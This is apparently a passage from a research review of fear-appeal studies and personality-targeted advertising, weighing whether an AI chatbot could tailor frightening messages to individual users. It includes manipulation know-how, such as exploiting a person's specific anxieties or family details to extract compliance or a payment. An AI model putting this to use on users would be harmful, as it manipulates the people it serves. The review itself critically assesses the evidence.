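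*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Kim Witte and Mike Allen, found that strong fear appeals produced the most behavior change when combined with high-efficacy messages, and the most defensive responses when combined with low-efficacy ones. Witte's theory predicts the second finding, but that finding concerns defensiveness rather than behavior, and someone can resent a warning and still act on it. *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk*, the meta-analysis in which de Hoog and her colleagues tested their stage model, proposes that defensive thinking even contributes to a fear appeal's success.

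The 2015 results contradict the strong claim that a fear appeal without an efficacy statement reduces compliance. Such messages had a smaller but clearly positive effect (0.21). Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average below zero in only one category, the 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as tanning. That average was −0.11, and its interval (−0.41 to 0.18) includes zero.

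However, people who receive a message that leaves out efficacy don't necessarily doubt the remedy. Someone who reads about car crashes without any assurance about seat belts probably already believes that seat belts work. The 2015 comparison is therefore weak evidence of how someone like Ruth would respond, the bank customer who may doubt her bank's safeguard because she has read that fraudsters coach their victims to turn it off.

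Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, applied a stricter standard, accepting only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy, in every combination, and that measured behavior. Six studies qualified. Threat had an effect only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy had an effect only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). They concluded that communicators should use threats only after pilot studies have shown that the intervention raises efficacy.

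Their figure for people with high efficacy, 0.31, is almost the same as Tannenbaum and colleagues' average for everyone. The two teams therefore differ mainly about people with low efficacy, and six studies are too few to show whether threats have no effect on them, help them slightly or make them less likely to act. Describing a good remedy also achieved little unless people felt threatened, a result less favorable to critics of fear appeals.

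Five years later, Gerjo Kok and four colleagues, including Peters and Ruiter, rejected fear appeals more broadly. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), they argued that frightening people changes behavior only under rare circumstances and that the existing evidence does not support a positive effect. They would accept as proper evidence experiments that randomly assign people to a threatening or non-threatening message, at both high and low efficacy, and measure behavior.

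Seven commentaries followed. In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, Malouff reduced the case to two premises, that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals change health behavior without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, disputed the conclusion, citing recent studies in which pictorial warnings reduced smoking. If the pictures work, either smokers are more confident that they can quit than Kok and colleagues assumed, or a threat can work on people who have little of that confidence. White and Albarracín wrote in the title of their commentary that fear appeals do change behavior in laboratory experiments.

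The Maastricht group's response narrowed the disagreement. The group argued that everyone involved accepts that threats have at best small effects on people with low efficacy, unless something also raises their efficacy. Brewer and colleagues, for example, had agreed that cigarette warnings would probably work even better with a message about self-efficacy. The remaining dispute was over whether a threat has little or no effect on people with low efficacy or makes them behave worse. The group was still deeply skeptical that perceived risk is the strongest influence on whether smokers quit, but conceded that it might be.

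About fifteen experiments in the 2015 meta-analysis allow a rough check, because they report the effect of fear separately for people who received stronger and weaker information about efficacy or coping. In all but three, fear had a larger effect with the stronger information. The effects average about 0.7 with stronger information; with weaker information, they average about 0.1 if every sample counts equally, or 0.3 if larger samples count for more. These figures support the Maastricht group's view that efficacy matters a great deal, but not the claim that fear usually backfires without it. They may exaggerate the contrast, since researchers who found one had more reason to report the two results separately.

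In Smalec and Klingle's experiment on bulimia, fear increased help-seeking among participants who read that asking for help would be easy (1.40) and reduced it among those who read that it would probably be difficult (−0.60). But each comparison involved only 22 people, so the second result is compatible with no backfire.

### Which reassurance matters

Most experiments have varied response efficacy and self-efficacy together, so it is hard to tell which of them a fear appeal needs. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, concluded that information about coping matters more than information about the threat, and that self-efficacy is especially important. Bigsby and Albarracín separated information about response efficacy from information about self-efficacy and reached a different conclusion about self-efficacy.

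Across 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action works and 0.18 when they gave no information about whether it does. Assuring people that they could carry out the action made no such difference, as the average was 0.29 with the assurance and 0.31 without it. These figures are adjusted for topic and for the other efficacy information.

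They then looked at 19 comparisons in which experimenters had varied the efficacy information within a frightening message. Stronger information raised intentions and behavior by 0.79 on average, more than twice the average effect of fear. The effect was similar whether the message covered response efficacy alone (0.73) or both kinds of efficacy (0.81). Part of the effect may come from the comparison groups, some of which read that the remedy worked badly or was hard to carry out.

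The evidence against self-efficacy is weaker than it first appears, because only one experiment (Wurtele and Maddux, 1987) varied self-efficacy information independently and measured intentions or behavior. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that the assurances in other experiments may have been too weak. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which classified interventions by the beliefs they had actually changed. Interventions that raised both self-efficacy and response efficacy had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for those that raised only response efficacy. Not all of these were fear appeals, and each figure comes from only seven or eight comparisons. It is still plausible that making a task easier has more effect than telling people it is easy.

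Bigsby and Albarracín also examined messages that cast doubt on their own advice, which come closer to testing the strong claim than messages that don't mention efficacy. Fear appeals that presented the remedy as ineffective still had an average effect of 0.23 across 17 comparisons, and those that presented it as difficult averaged 0.09 across ten (interval −0.05 to 0.23). The researchers noted that experimenters may have made the frightening versions more persuasive in other ways, which would hide a backfire. Even so, a fear appeal that offers a poor remedy seems more likely to have little or no effect than to push people in the opposite direction.

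### Newer evidence on behavior and resistance

Bigsby and Albarracín's search ended in September 2019, and much of the newer work concerns vaccination. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, covers 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and led people to look for more information. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. In it, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got the vaccine.

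A fear appeal can also strengthen belief in a danger other than the one it describes, an effect that measures of compliance do not detect. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues used images of sick children to make the risks of disease more vivid. The images strengthened people's belief in the false link between vaccines and autism. A tailored message could have a similar effect, particularly if the recipient already fears the recommended action.

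Research on reactance suggests that bad news alone does not make people resist. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) found no significant difference in anger between messages about what people stand to lose and messages about what they stand to gain (*r* = −0.03 across six comparisons). Angrier people were less persuaded (*r* = −0.23 across 42 comparisons), but this may be because people who already disagreed with a message were angrier about it. Researchers also study reactance to language that threatens people's freedom to choose. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled health studies of such language with 10,658 participants. Emphasizing a loss differs from frightening someone, but if the result for loss messages also holds for fear appeals, a persuader could describe a danger without provoking much resistance, as long as the recipient still feels free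 to refuse.

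## Experiments on anxious recipients and personally relevant dangers

In most of these experiments, everyone in a group read about the same danger, regardless of what they worried about. A system that tailors fear appeals would choose a danger that already troubles the recipient. This might make the message more persuasive, because the recipient cares about the danger, or less persuasive, because the recipient has more reason to avoid the message. Some older experiments bear on this question because the researchers compared recipients who differed in how anxious they were or in how much the danger concerned them.

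These comparisons involve three things that people often confuse. General anxiety, which psychologists call trait anxiety, is a tendency to worry about many things, and it overlaps with neuroticism. Specific anxiety is worry about one particular danger. Real risk is how likely the danger is to happen to someone, whether or not they worry about it. Ruth, the bank customer, dreads losing her savings to fraud but may be calm about everything else. A neighbor who talks to every stranger who phones may never think about fraud, yet be far more likely than Ruth to lose money to it. A letter about fraud is relevant to both, but they may react differently.

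### Generally anxious people

The collection by Tannenbaum and colleagues includes two experiments that compared more and less anxious people. In 1954, Janis and Feshbach found that a frightening message did worse than a milder one in both groups, but especially among the more anxious (*d* = −0.68 among 51 people, compared with −0.14 among 80 less anxious people). In 1970, Wheatley and Oshikawa found that a more frightening message improved attitudes among 49 people low in anxiety (0.30) and slightly worsened them among 47 people high in anxiety (−0.14).

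Both results fit Janis's curve if anxious people start nearer its peak, but either could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two groups in the 1970 experiment is 0.44 (95 percent interval about −0.36 to 1.24). Pooling the two experiments gives a gap of 0.50 (interval −0.04 to 1.03). Anxious people may therefore respond much less well to frightening messages than calm people, or about equally well.

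In *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, the French version of their 2000 meta-analysis, Allen and Witte (2004) reported that recipients' anxiety neither affected persuasion nor changed the effect of a stronger fear appeal. Recipients' other characteristics seldom changed that effect either. Allen and Witte named two exceptions, each from a single study: how much people enjoy thinking and how they deal with uncertainty.

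Witte and Morrison (2000), in *Examining the influence of trait anxiety/repression‐sensitization on individuals’ reactions to fear appeals*, studied messages that promoted condoms to prevent AIDS. Anxiety influenced how people perceived the threat and the efficacy of the recommended action, and it was related to defensive avoidance. It had no apparent influence on their attitudes, intentions or behavior, or on whether they felt manipulated. Correctly identifying someone as a worrier would therefore help a system predict how the message would feel to that person, but would be little help in predicting whether they would comply.

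Anxiety may matter only in particular circumstances. Janssens and De Pelsmacker (2007) showed anti-speeding advertisements to 197 people. Their main finding about anxiety was that *calm* people had better attitudes after a frightening advertisement if the material around it was also negative. This largely held for drivers but not for non-drivers. A persuader would find it hard to exploit a pattern that depends on so many conditions, and the pattern may not replicate.

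### People who avoid threatening information

How people cope with anxiety may predict their response to fear appeals better than how anxious they are. Psychologists distinguish repressors, who push threatening thoughts away, from sensitizers, who dwell on them. A 1980 experiment by Hill and Gardner measured behavior and found that a highly frightening message did better than a moderate one among sensitizers (0.65) but no better among repressors (−0.07). Each of the four groups had only 11 to 15 people, so the interval for the difference between sensitizers and repressors is wide, from about −0.4 to 1.8.

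This result is also hard to reconcile with the 1970 experiment. Sensitizers usually score high on anxiety questionnaires, so one experiment suggests that anxious people should be frightened more and the other suggests that they should be frightened less. Witte and Morrison pointed out that researchers' definitions of anxiety and repression do not match the questionnaires used to measure them, which may explain some of the confusion.

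The psychologists Steffen Nestler and Boris Egloff measured avoidance more directly. In 2010 they gave 297 people either a high-threat or a low-threat message. After the high-threat message, people who habitually avoid threatening information had less favorable attitudes and intentions than people who don't. The avoiders responded better to the low-threat message, according to BPS Research Digest's *Scary health messages can backfire* (2010). Nestler and Egloff recommended fitting messages to people's characteristics instead of giving everyone the same threat.

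Their 2012 follow-up, an internet study with 289 people, also varied whether the message offered an effective remedy. Avoidance made a difference only when the message offered one. Among people who read the high-threat message with an effective remedy, avoiders again had less favorable attitudes and intentions, apparently because they judged the danger to be less severe. Witte's model suggests the opposite, since it predicts avoidance mainly when the remedy looks poor. One possible reason is that a frightening message with a poor remedy persuades hardly anyone, so avoiders can't respond much less favorably than others.

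Some evidence also concerns behavior. Williams-Piehota and colleagues (2005), in *Matching health messages to monitor-blunter coping styles to motivate screening mammography*, distinguished monitors, who seek out information about threats, from blunters, who distract themselves from it. They phoned women with a message written for one style or the other, then mailed a matching brochure and refrigerator magnet. Six months later, messages that matched a woman's style had led to more mammograms than mismatched messages, but the difference was significant only for blunters. Because the comparison was with mismatched messages, part of the difference could be due to those messages discouraging screening, rather than to matched messages working better than a standard one.

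These experiments suggest that a persuader should describe the danger less vividly to some people, but those people can be hard to identify. A chatbot can recognize an avoider who changes the subject whenever illness comes up, but many avoiders will never mention illness.

### People at real risk

In 1987 the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave men and women an article linking caffeine to fibrocystic disease, which it presented as a precursor of breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine believed the link less than women who consumed little. Men, who had nothing to fear from the disease, showed no such difference, so heavy consumers were not simply better informed about caffeine. In 1992, Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken found the same difference between women who drank coffee and women who didn't. *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?* (Sherman, Nelson and Steele, 2000) describes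 the coffee drinkers as reading the article closely but being more critical of the parts that connected caffeine with cancer.

Researchers often cite these results as evidence that relevant threats fail. But people at risk can be more skeptical than others and still respond to a more frightening message. Liberman and Chaiken used versions that differed in threat, and Tannenbaum and colleagues put the effect of the more threatening version on intentions at 0.35 for both groups. (Identical effects in groups of identical size suggest that the meta-analysts may have had only an overall result and applied it to both, so this is weak evidence of a tie.)

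Their collection contains other experiments that separated people by their exposure to the danger. Seven examples are below, with the number of people in parentheses.

| More exposed group | Effect of fear (*d*) | Less exposed group | Effect of fear (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not vaccinated before, 1965 | 0.60 (59) | Vaccinated before | 0.36 (88) |
| Smokers, 1966 | −1.57 (52) | Nonsmokers | −0.02 (48) |
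| Smokers, 1970 | 0.47 (40) | Nonsmokers | 0.82 (40) |
| Marijuana users, 1974 | −0.17 (249) | Nonusers | −0.05 (856) |
| Coffee drinkers, 1992 | 0.35 (86) | Non-drinkers | 0.35 (86) |
| People who don't use condoms, 1999 | −0.68 (27) | Regular users | 0.66 (34) |
| Drivers, 2007 | 0.01 (89) | Non-drivers | −0.04 (95) |

In four of the seven experiments, fear helped the exposed group less or harmed it more. The two large gaps between groups come from small samples, and the largest experiment, on marijuana, found hardly any gap. Across all the studies they collected, Tannenbaum and colleagues found nearly the same effect in samples of people who had not yet adopted the recommended behavior (0.30) and people who already had (0.34). Being at real risk therefore doesn't reliably make people resistant to fear appeals, though it may for some habits.

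Smokers and nonsmokers differ in many ways besides their risk of cancer, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of personal risk. In 1986, Jemmott and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing an enzyme deficiency and varying whether participants believed they had it. Those who believed they had it rated it as less serious than those who didn't. Convincing people that a danger applies to them may therefore make it seem milder, which would cancel part of the gain from tailoring.

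In a 1996 experiment by Morris and Swann, a film about young people with AIDS led students without sexual experience to see themselves as more at risk of HIV than similar students who hadn't watched it. But it backfired with sexually experienced students, who saw themselves as less at risk than those who hadn't watched it. This doesn't necessarily mean the film made anyone less careful.

### Testing whether people are defending themselves

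The coffee drinkers might have rejected the caffeine article because they found the evidence poor. Self-affirmation experiments test another explanation, based on Claude Steele's theory that people want to see themselves as moral, capable and sensible. According to this theory, a message linking their own habit to cancer threatens that self-image. Reminding them of something else they value should then make them less defensive, even though the reminder contains no information about caffeine.

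Sherman and colleagues tried this with 60 women at Stanford, 28 of whom drank coffee. The women read the article Liberman and Chaiken had used. Then, as part of what the experimenter presented as a separate study, they filled in a scale about either the most or the least important to them of five personal values. Among women who considered their least important value, coffee drinkers accepted the article's conclusions less than non-drinkers did (4.15 against 6.22 on a 9-point scale). Among women who considered their most important value, coffee drinkers accepted them more (7.23 against 5.81). Coffee drinkers who considered their most important value also had a stronger intention to cut down on caffeine than those who considered their least important one (6.10 against 2.73).

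The exercise hardly changed non-drinkers' answers, so it did not just make people more agreeable. It did not improve their mood either. These results support the idea that coffee drinkers were protecting their self-image, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. The difference in intentions corresponds to a *d* of about 1.9, more than six times the average effect of a fear appeal, and it comes from only 28 people.

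A second experiment measured behavior. Sexually active students spent five minutes writing about a value that was either important or unimportant to them, then watched a film about young people with AIDS. Those who wrote about an important value saw themselves as more at risk and were more likely to buy the condoms offered at ten cents each. *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information* (2009) reports further evidence from 84 coffee drinkers and non-drinkers, who affirmed a value before reading about caffeine.

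If people resist fear appeals to defend their self-image, experiments on smokers and coffee drinkers may exaggerate the resistance that a tailored appeal would meet, because those messages tell people that they are harming themselves. A burglary or a phone fraud is not the victim's fault, so a warning about it threatens the recipient's self-image less. Sherman and colleagues draw a similar distinction to explain why personal relevance often makes good arguments *more* persuasive when a person's interests are at stake but their self-image isn't. A persuader who knew someone well could choose dangers that threaten only their interests. A chatbot could also ask about a user's grandchildren before giving a warning, though users who saw the purpose might resent it.

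Defensiveness may also reduce compliance only slightly. Allen and Witte found that stronger fear appeals produced more defensive responses (*r* = 0.20) and that people with more defensive responses accepted the advice less (*r* = −0.18). Multiplying the two gives −0.04, which is small compared with the positive correlations of 0.11 to 0.15 between stronger fear appeals and attitudes, intentions and behavior. Some defensive people comply anyway. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a four-country study of cigarette labels in which smokers who reacted against the labels more strongly were slightly more likely to try to quit.

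### Attention to threatening and tailored messages

People can also defend themselves by not paying attention, which questionnaires detect poorly. Kessels and colleagues (2010), in *Increased attention but more efficient disengagement*, recorded the brain activity of 29 students, some of whom smoked. In the type of task they used, a cue draws attention to one place and the target sometimes appears in another, so people have to shift their attention. The P300, a brain response roughly 300 milliseconds after an event, was smaller when smokers shifted away from high-threat material than from low-threat material. The researchers concluded that smokers found it easier to turn away from the more threatening material.

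Tailoring, by contrast, seems to increase attention. Ruiter and colleagues (2006), in *Increased attention for computer tailored health communications*, had 24 students read nutrition messages while listening for occasional odd sounds, and concluded from their brain responses that tailored messages received more attention. In 2011 the Maastricht researchers varied tailoring and threat in the same experiment. Tailored messages received more attention than standard ones, and low-threat messages received more than high-threat ones. So tailoring may make up for some of the attention that a frightening message loses, but a tailored, low-threat message would hold attention better.

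*Reactions to threatening health messages* (2012) treats brain studies as confirmation that the people most at risk pay the least attention to threats. Experiments with a few dozen students can't support such a general claim, and Janssens and De Pelsmacker found that more frightening advertisements attracted more attention. Both findings could be true if threats attract attention at first but people then quickly look away. Even then, people may have understood the message before looking away.

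### Looking for the best match

In *Designing Effective Health Communications*, Keller and Lehmann (2008) pooled 60 studies with about 22,500 participants to find which messages work well for which recipients. They examined how 22 message tactics and six personal characteristics related to people's intentions. One characteristic was involvement, or how much the topic matters to someone. Moderate fear did slightly better than low fear whether involvement was high or low, but neither difference was significant. The analysis cannot show whether generally anxious people respond differently, because the researchers counted anxiety as a form of fear.

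Tailored messages did not do significantly better than standard ones, although fewer than 4 percent of the experimental conditions used tailoring. People preoccupied with safety responded better to messages about what they could gain than to messages about what they might lose, the opposite of what the researchers expected. People preoccupied with growth and accomplishment responded better to messages about losses. A persuader who matched messages to personality by intuition would have chosen the less effective message for both groups.

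These matches may not be reliable either. The researchers' final model kept seven pairs, but 22 tactics and six characteristics make up to 132, and about 13 of those would look significant by chance at the lenient threshold they used.

They also found that messages about harm to other people, such as friends and family, raised intentions more than messages about harm to the recipient. This result depends on the statistical model, since the raw correlation was slightly in the opposite direction (−0.13). But two experiments in the collection by Tannenbaum and colleagues support it. In Powell's 1965 experiment, the effect of fear was 0.84 when the threat was to the listener's family and −0.52 when it was to the listener. In Keller and Block's 1996 experiment, it was 0.84 when the message referred to someone else and −0.01 when it referred to the reader. Each of these effects comes from about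 50 people or fewer. If they replicate, the most effective personal detail to use in a message to Ruth might be that she has a daughter.

### Worry about the danger itself

The concern about AI-tailored fear appeals depends mostly on people's anxiety about specific dangers, which researchers have studied the least. Jepson and Chaiken found that people with a chronic fear of cancer were less likely to notice logical errors in messages about it. This helps a persuader with a weak argument. Attitudes that people form without much scrutiny are easier to change later, so it particularly helps a persuader who needs only a single payment.

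On the other hand, people have usually heard a lot about the things they fear. In a 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer, a more frightening message had almost no effect on intentions to use marijuana, but a very large effect (1.66, among 194 people) on intentions to use a drug invented by the researchers. Warning recipients about a danger they have never thought about may therefore work better than appealing to a familiar fear, though one experiment can't establish that.

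People can also fear the remedy, as did the students afraid of needles whose responses to a flu message Shen and Dillard reanalyzed. The description "anxious about flu shots" would not be enough for a system to choose between describing the disease and talking about the needle.

A system could try to infer general anxiety from a person's likes or writing style, as Cambridge Analytica claimed to do, but this is the characteristic from which researchers have learned least about compliance. Users may tell a chatbot directly about a specific anxiety. Real risk depends on facts such as age, address, habits and medical history, some of which users reveal when they ask for help. A user who asks how to stop smoking, for example, has disclosed a risk but not necessarily a fear.

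Experimenters mostly measured characteristics such as anxiety and smoking, and randomly assigned only the messages. Differences in how anxious and calm people responded, or smokers and nonsmokers, could therefore be due to something else about them. Jemmott's experiment with an invented deficiency is an exception, but it varied whether people believed they were at risk, not what they already feared.

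*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports a 2021 experiment that came closer to tailoring the danger itself. Moussaoui and colleagues asked 230 people in Mexico and Chile about their unhealthy habits, then showed each person videos about the dangers of those habits. Adding advice on how to change made no significant difference to intentions. People who tried not to think about the dangers were less inclined to change, but people who denied the dangers were not. The videos were matched to people's habits rather than their worries. Because everyone saw matched videos, the experiment cannot show whether matching strengthened their response.

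## Experiments on psychological targeting before language models

Before language models, researchers in marketing and politics ran many experiments comparing messages matched to their recipients with other messages, but very few used fear appeals. The experiments usually matched an advertisement to one of the Big Five personality traits, so the results are a fair test of Alexander Nix's idea that personality predicts which message will work.

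### Advertisements for neurotic people

For *Personalized Persuasion* (2012), Jacob Hirsh, Sonia Kang and Galen Bodenhausen wrote five advertisements for the same mobile phone, one for each Big Five trait, changing only the paragraph beside the picture. The version for extraverts promised excitement, while the one for neurotic people included the line "Stay safe and secure with the XPhone," according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*. Hirsh explained in *Personality-Targeted Advertisements* that each of the 324 participants saw all five, rated how persuasive they were and indicated whether they would buy the phone. Every version got better ratings from people whose personality it matched.

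The experiment is weak evidence about fear, because the advertisement offered safety without describing a danger. Participants didn't have to buy anything, and seeing five versions of one advertisement probably made the differences more obvious than they would be in everyday life.

Other marketing studies also suggest that neurotic people respond to reassurance. *Using AI predicted personality to enhance advertising effectiveness* (2021), which began with data on 35,264 bank customers, found that reducing perceived risk was what mattered for neurotic customers. Chen, Haber and colleagues (2015) measured people's personalities and their reactions to an advertisement on Twitter, and found that people *low* in neuroticism responded more favorably. A persuader might therefore use a neuroticism score to decide whom not to target. However, in an experiment with mock Facebook advertisements, summarized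 by YouGov, people were less inclined to avoid advertisements that matched their personality, including their level of neuroticism. These advertisements were for a new product, though, and gave people little to defend themselves against.

Krotzek (2019), in *Inside the Voter's Mind*, tested an appeal closer to Nix's burglar example. He invented an independent candidate for Congress and wrote five Facebook-style advertisements for him, including one for neurotic voters about threats, uncertainty and social exclusion. The 199 participants took a personality test, and each then saw one randomly chosen advertisement for up to 30 seconds. Krotzek measured the match as each person's score, from 1 to 5, on the trait their advertisement targeted. Each extra point of match made people feel 3.7 points warmer toward the candidate on a 100-point scale (95 percent interval 0.1 to 7.2). It did not significantly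 change how likely they thought they were to vote for him (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 10, interval −0.27 to 0.40).

Even the warmer feelings may not be due to matching. Someone who scores high on agreeableness may like most candidates, whatever the advertisement, and Krotzek did not separate that tendency from the effect of matching. None of the five advertisements had a significant effect when he analyzed it alone, and only 40 people saw the threatening one.

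### Political advertisements matched to extraversion

In *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting* (2022), Brahim Zarouali and his colleagues inferred people's personality from their writing, as a chatbot might. Participants wrote on a mock social media site, and an algorithm estimated from the text how extraverted they were. Participants then saw a political advertisement that either matched this estimate or didn't. A second experiment repeated this with emotionally charged advertisements. The researchers concluded that matching advertisements were more persuasive, including when the match was emotional. This comes closer than the other political experiments to inferring an anxiety and writing a message to fit, but introverts are not necessarily anxious.

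Tom Dobber, one of the researchers, described the likely effect as modest. He said in DutchNews.nl's *Micro-targeting can influence voting choice, UvA research project shows* (2020) that targeting would not move a supporter of the right-wing VVD to the left-wing GroenLinks, but could be the final push for someone choosing between parties. The experiments had tested only the easier case. *Is Personality Key?* (Decker and Krämer, 2023) points out that the advertisements came from parties that already fitted the participants' broader political views.

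Decker and Krämer invented a German political party and showed 368 people its advertisements on topics such as coal-fired power stations and bicycle-friendly streets. Some participants read statements they agreed with, and others read statements they opposed. The wording was either confident, to suit extraverts, or made up of questions and suggestions, to suit introverts. Agreeing with people's existing opinions was effective. Matching the wording to their extraversion affected how they rated the advertisement, but the researchers concluded that personality matching alone might not be the best approach.

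When a statement contradicted people's opinions, they were more willing to vote for the party if the wording was tentative. This fits the theory of reactance and gives persuaders an easier alternative to personality profiling, which is to use more tentative wording with anyone likely to disagree.

*Personality and susceptibility to political microtargeting* (2024), a preregistered follow-up to the Amsterdam experiments, matched rational and emotional advertisements to whether people rely more on thinking or feeling. This distinction comes from the Myers-Briggs personality test. Among 280 participants, matching improved attitudes and voting intentions when the researchers used people's own questionnaire answers. They found no significant effect when they used an algorithm's estimate of the same trait, which is usually all a real campaign would have.

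### Purchases on Facebook

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, and measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. Facebook let advertisers select people by their likes but not by personality, so the team used a database of users' likes and questionnaire scores to find likes that were typical of each trait. For example, liking "Stargate" suggested introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" suggested extraversion.

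The first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, showed advertisements written for introverts or extraverts to women of both types. Of those who saw a matching advertisement, 15.1 in 100,000 bought something, compared with 9.8 in 100,000 of those who saw a mismatched one. That is a ratio of 1.54 (interval 1.25 to 1.90), or one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women reached. Matching made no difference to clicks. The second campaign matched advertisements for a crossword app to people's openness. People who saw a matching advertisement were 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install the app.

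In the third campaign, the researchers advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were more introverted than average. The company's usual advertisement began "Ready? FIRE!" and promised intense action. The tailored one offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. It raised installs from 0.32 to 0.37 percent of the people reached. This relative gain of 15 percent amounted to one extra install for every 2,000 people. Only this campaign compared tailoring with an ordinary message. The abstract's figure of up to 50 percent more purchases comes from comparing matched with mismatched advertisements.

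These ratios can also overstate the effect on more common actions, because buying from an advertisement is so rare that a tiny change in people's inclinations can produce a large ratio. Under the threshold assumption used earlier to convert effect sizes, the difference in the beauty campaign is a *d* of only about 0.11. That would raise a compliance rate of 20 percent to about 23 percent, whereas multiplying it by 1.54 would give 31 percent.

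Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not randomly decided who saw which advertisement. Its system aims each one at the users most likely to respond. The introverts who saw the advertisement for introverts may therefore have differed from those who saw the one for extraverts, for example by being more interested in make-up. *The A-B Test Deception* makes the same point about advertising platforms' testing tools. Even when a platform assigns advertisements at random, its algorithm can deliver each one to a different mix of people.

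The team replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain the results. To produce them, it would have had to show matched advertisements to people who were already more likely to buy than those shown mismatched ones, in both audiences. That is possible, because a system that predicts responses may detect that introverts prefer a certain advertisement and then show it to the introverts most likely to buy.

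Two details of the data strengthen the objection. In the crossword campaign's audience of people low in openness, the advertisement written for them reached 18,210 people and the other advertisement reached 8,926. Random delivery with equal budgets should have produced similar numbers. In the beauty campaign, matched and mismatched advertisements attracted clicks from the same share of women (0.33 percent), but 4.6 percent of those who clicked on a matched advertisement made a purchase, compared with 3.0 percent for mismatched ones. Wording should affect whether people click at least as much as whether they buy afterwards, so the two types of advertisement may have attracted clicks from different kinds of women.

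Another group of critics, Sharp and colleagues, argued that the findings refute psychological targeting rather than support it. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected this in *Reply to Sharp et al*. The campaigns do show that more people bought or installed something when the advertisement matched. How much of that difference a persuader could obtain by matching depends on delivery and on what the persuader would otherwise have sent.

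### Why the comparison message matters so much

The table shows purchases or installs per 100,000 people in the first two campaigns, calculated from the numbers that Matz and colleagues reported.

| Audience | Ad for introverts or low openness | Ad for extraverts or high openness |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts (beauty retailer) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts (beauty retailer) | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| Low openness (crossword app) | 956 | 415 |
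| High openness (crossword app) | 537 | 478 |

The advantage of more than 50 percent comes from comparing matched advertisements with mismatched ones. A retailer that knew nothing about personality could instead test both advertisements and send the better one to everybody. For the beauty retailer, that would be the advertisement for introverts, which would have led to 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women if the two audiences were equally large, compared with 15.1 for matching. This reduces the advantage of matching to 11 percent, all of it from extraverts, among whom the difference between the two advertisements could be due to chance.

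For the crossword app, matching had no advantage over the better advertisement. The one written for people low in openness did better with *both* audiences, although the difference among people high in openness was not significant. The researchers' theory about what open people like was therefore no help in choosing a message for them. (These calculations depend on the same nonrandom delivery as the original results.)

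Any experiment that compares matched with mismatched messages measures *g* + *l*, where *g* is what a matched message gains over a generic one and *l* is what a mismatched message loses. With the invented figures used earlier, the measured difference would be 8 percentage points, although the persuader's average gain was only 1.8. Such losses may occur in politics, since Krotzek cites work by Hersh and Schaffner in which appeals aimed at the wrong voters harmed campaigns.

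In 2022, Keven Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues published the largest synthesis, which combined 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives, such as their goals and values. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) cites the average effect as a correlation of about 0.20, while *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (Simchon, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) cites 0.17. These correspond to a *d* of 0.41 and 0.35, both larger than the average effect of a fear appeal (0.29). But where a test compared a matched message with one matched to the opposite motive, the effect includes the harm done by the bad match. The average also combines effects on behavior with effects on attitudes and intentions.

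Tailored health messages have had a smaller effect. In 2007, Seth Noar, Christina Benac and Melissa Harris pooled 57 studies of printed materials, such as letters and booklets, that used information about each recipient to encourage changes like quitting smoking or getting a mammogram. Across 58,454 participants, the average correlation was 0.074, or a *d* of about 0.15, which would raise a compliance rate of 20 percent to about 24 percent. The researchers often knew facts that were far more relevant than a personality score, such as how ready someone was to quit and what was stopping them. But they were often trying to change habits, which may partly explain the smaller effect.

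In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues compared targeting with showing everyone the best single message. They tested a set of political messages on a sample of Americans and used machine learning, rather than a theory, to find which message worked best for which people. They then showed new participants the message this strategy picked for them, the message that had done best overall, or one chosen at random. When all the messages concerned the same policy, targeting had an estimated advantage of at least 70 percent over the alternatives.

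A relative advantage of that size can still be small in absolute terms. If the best single message moved opinion by 3 points, for example, targeting would move it by about 5. The advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies the team studied, and it was more limited when the team used targeting to choose which policy to talk about. Targeting on several personal characteristics worked no better than targeting on one. So a persuader may gain more by testing many messages than by collecting more data about each recipient, and knowing someone's party affiliation, for instance, might be as useful as having their personality profile.

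Targeting also can't gain much if people respond to messages in nearly the same way, however much the system knows about them. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 randomized experiments on American political advertisements. The effects were small and varied little with the message or the recipient. Targeting may gain more with fear appeals if the wide variation in their effects comes partly from differences between recipients.

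### Inferring neuroticism from likes and text

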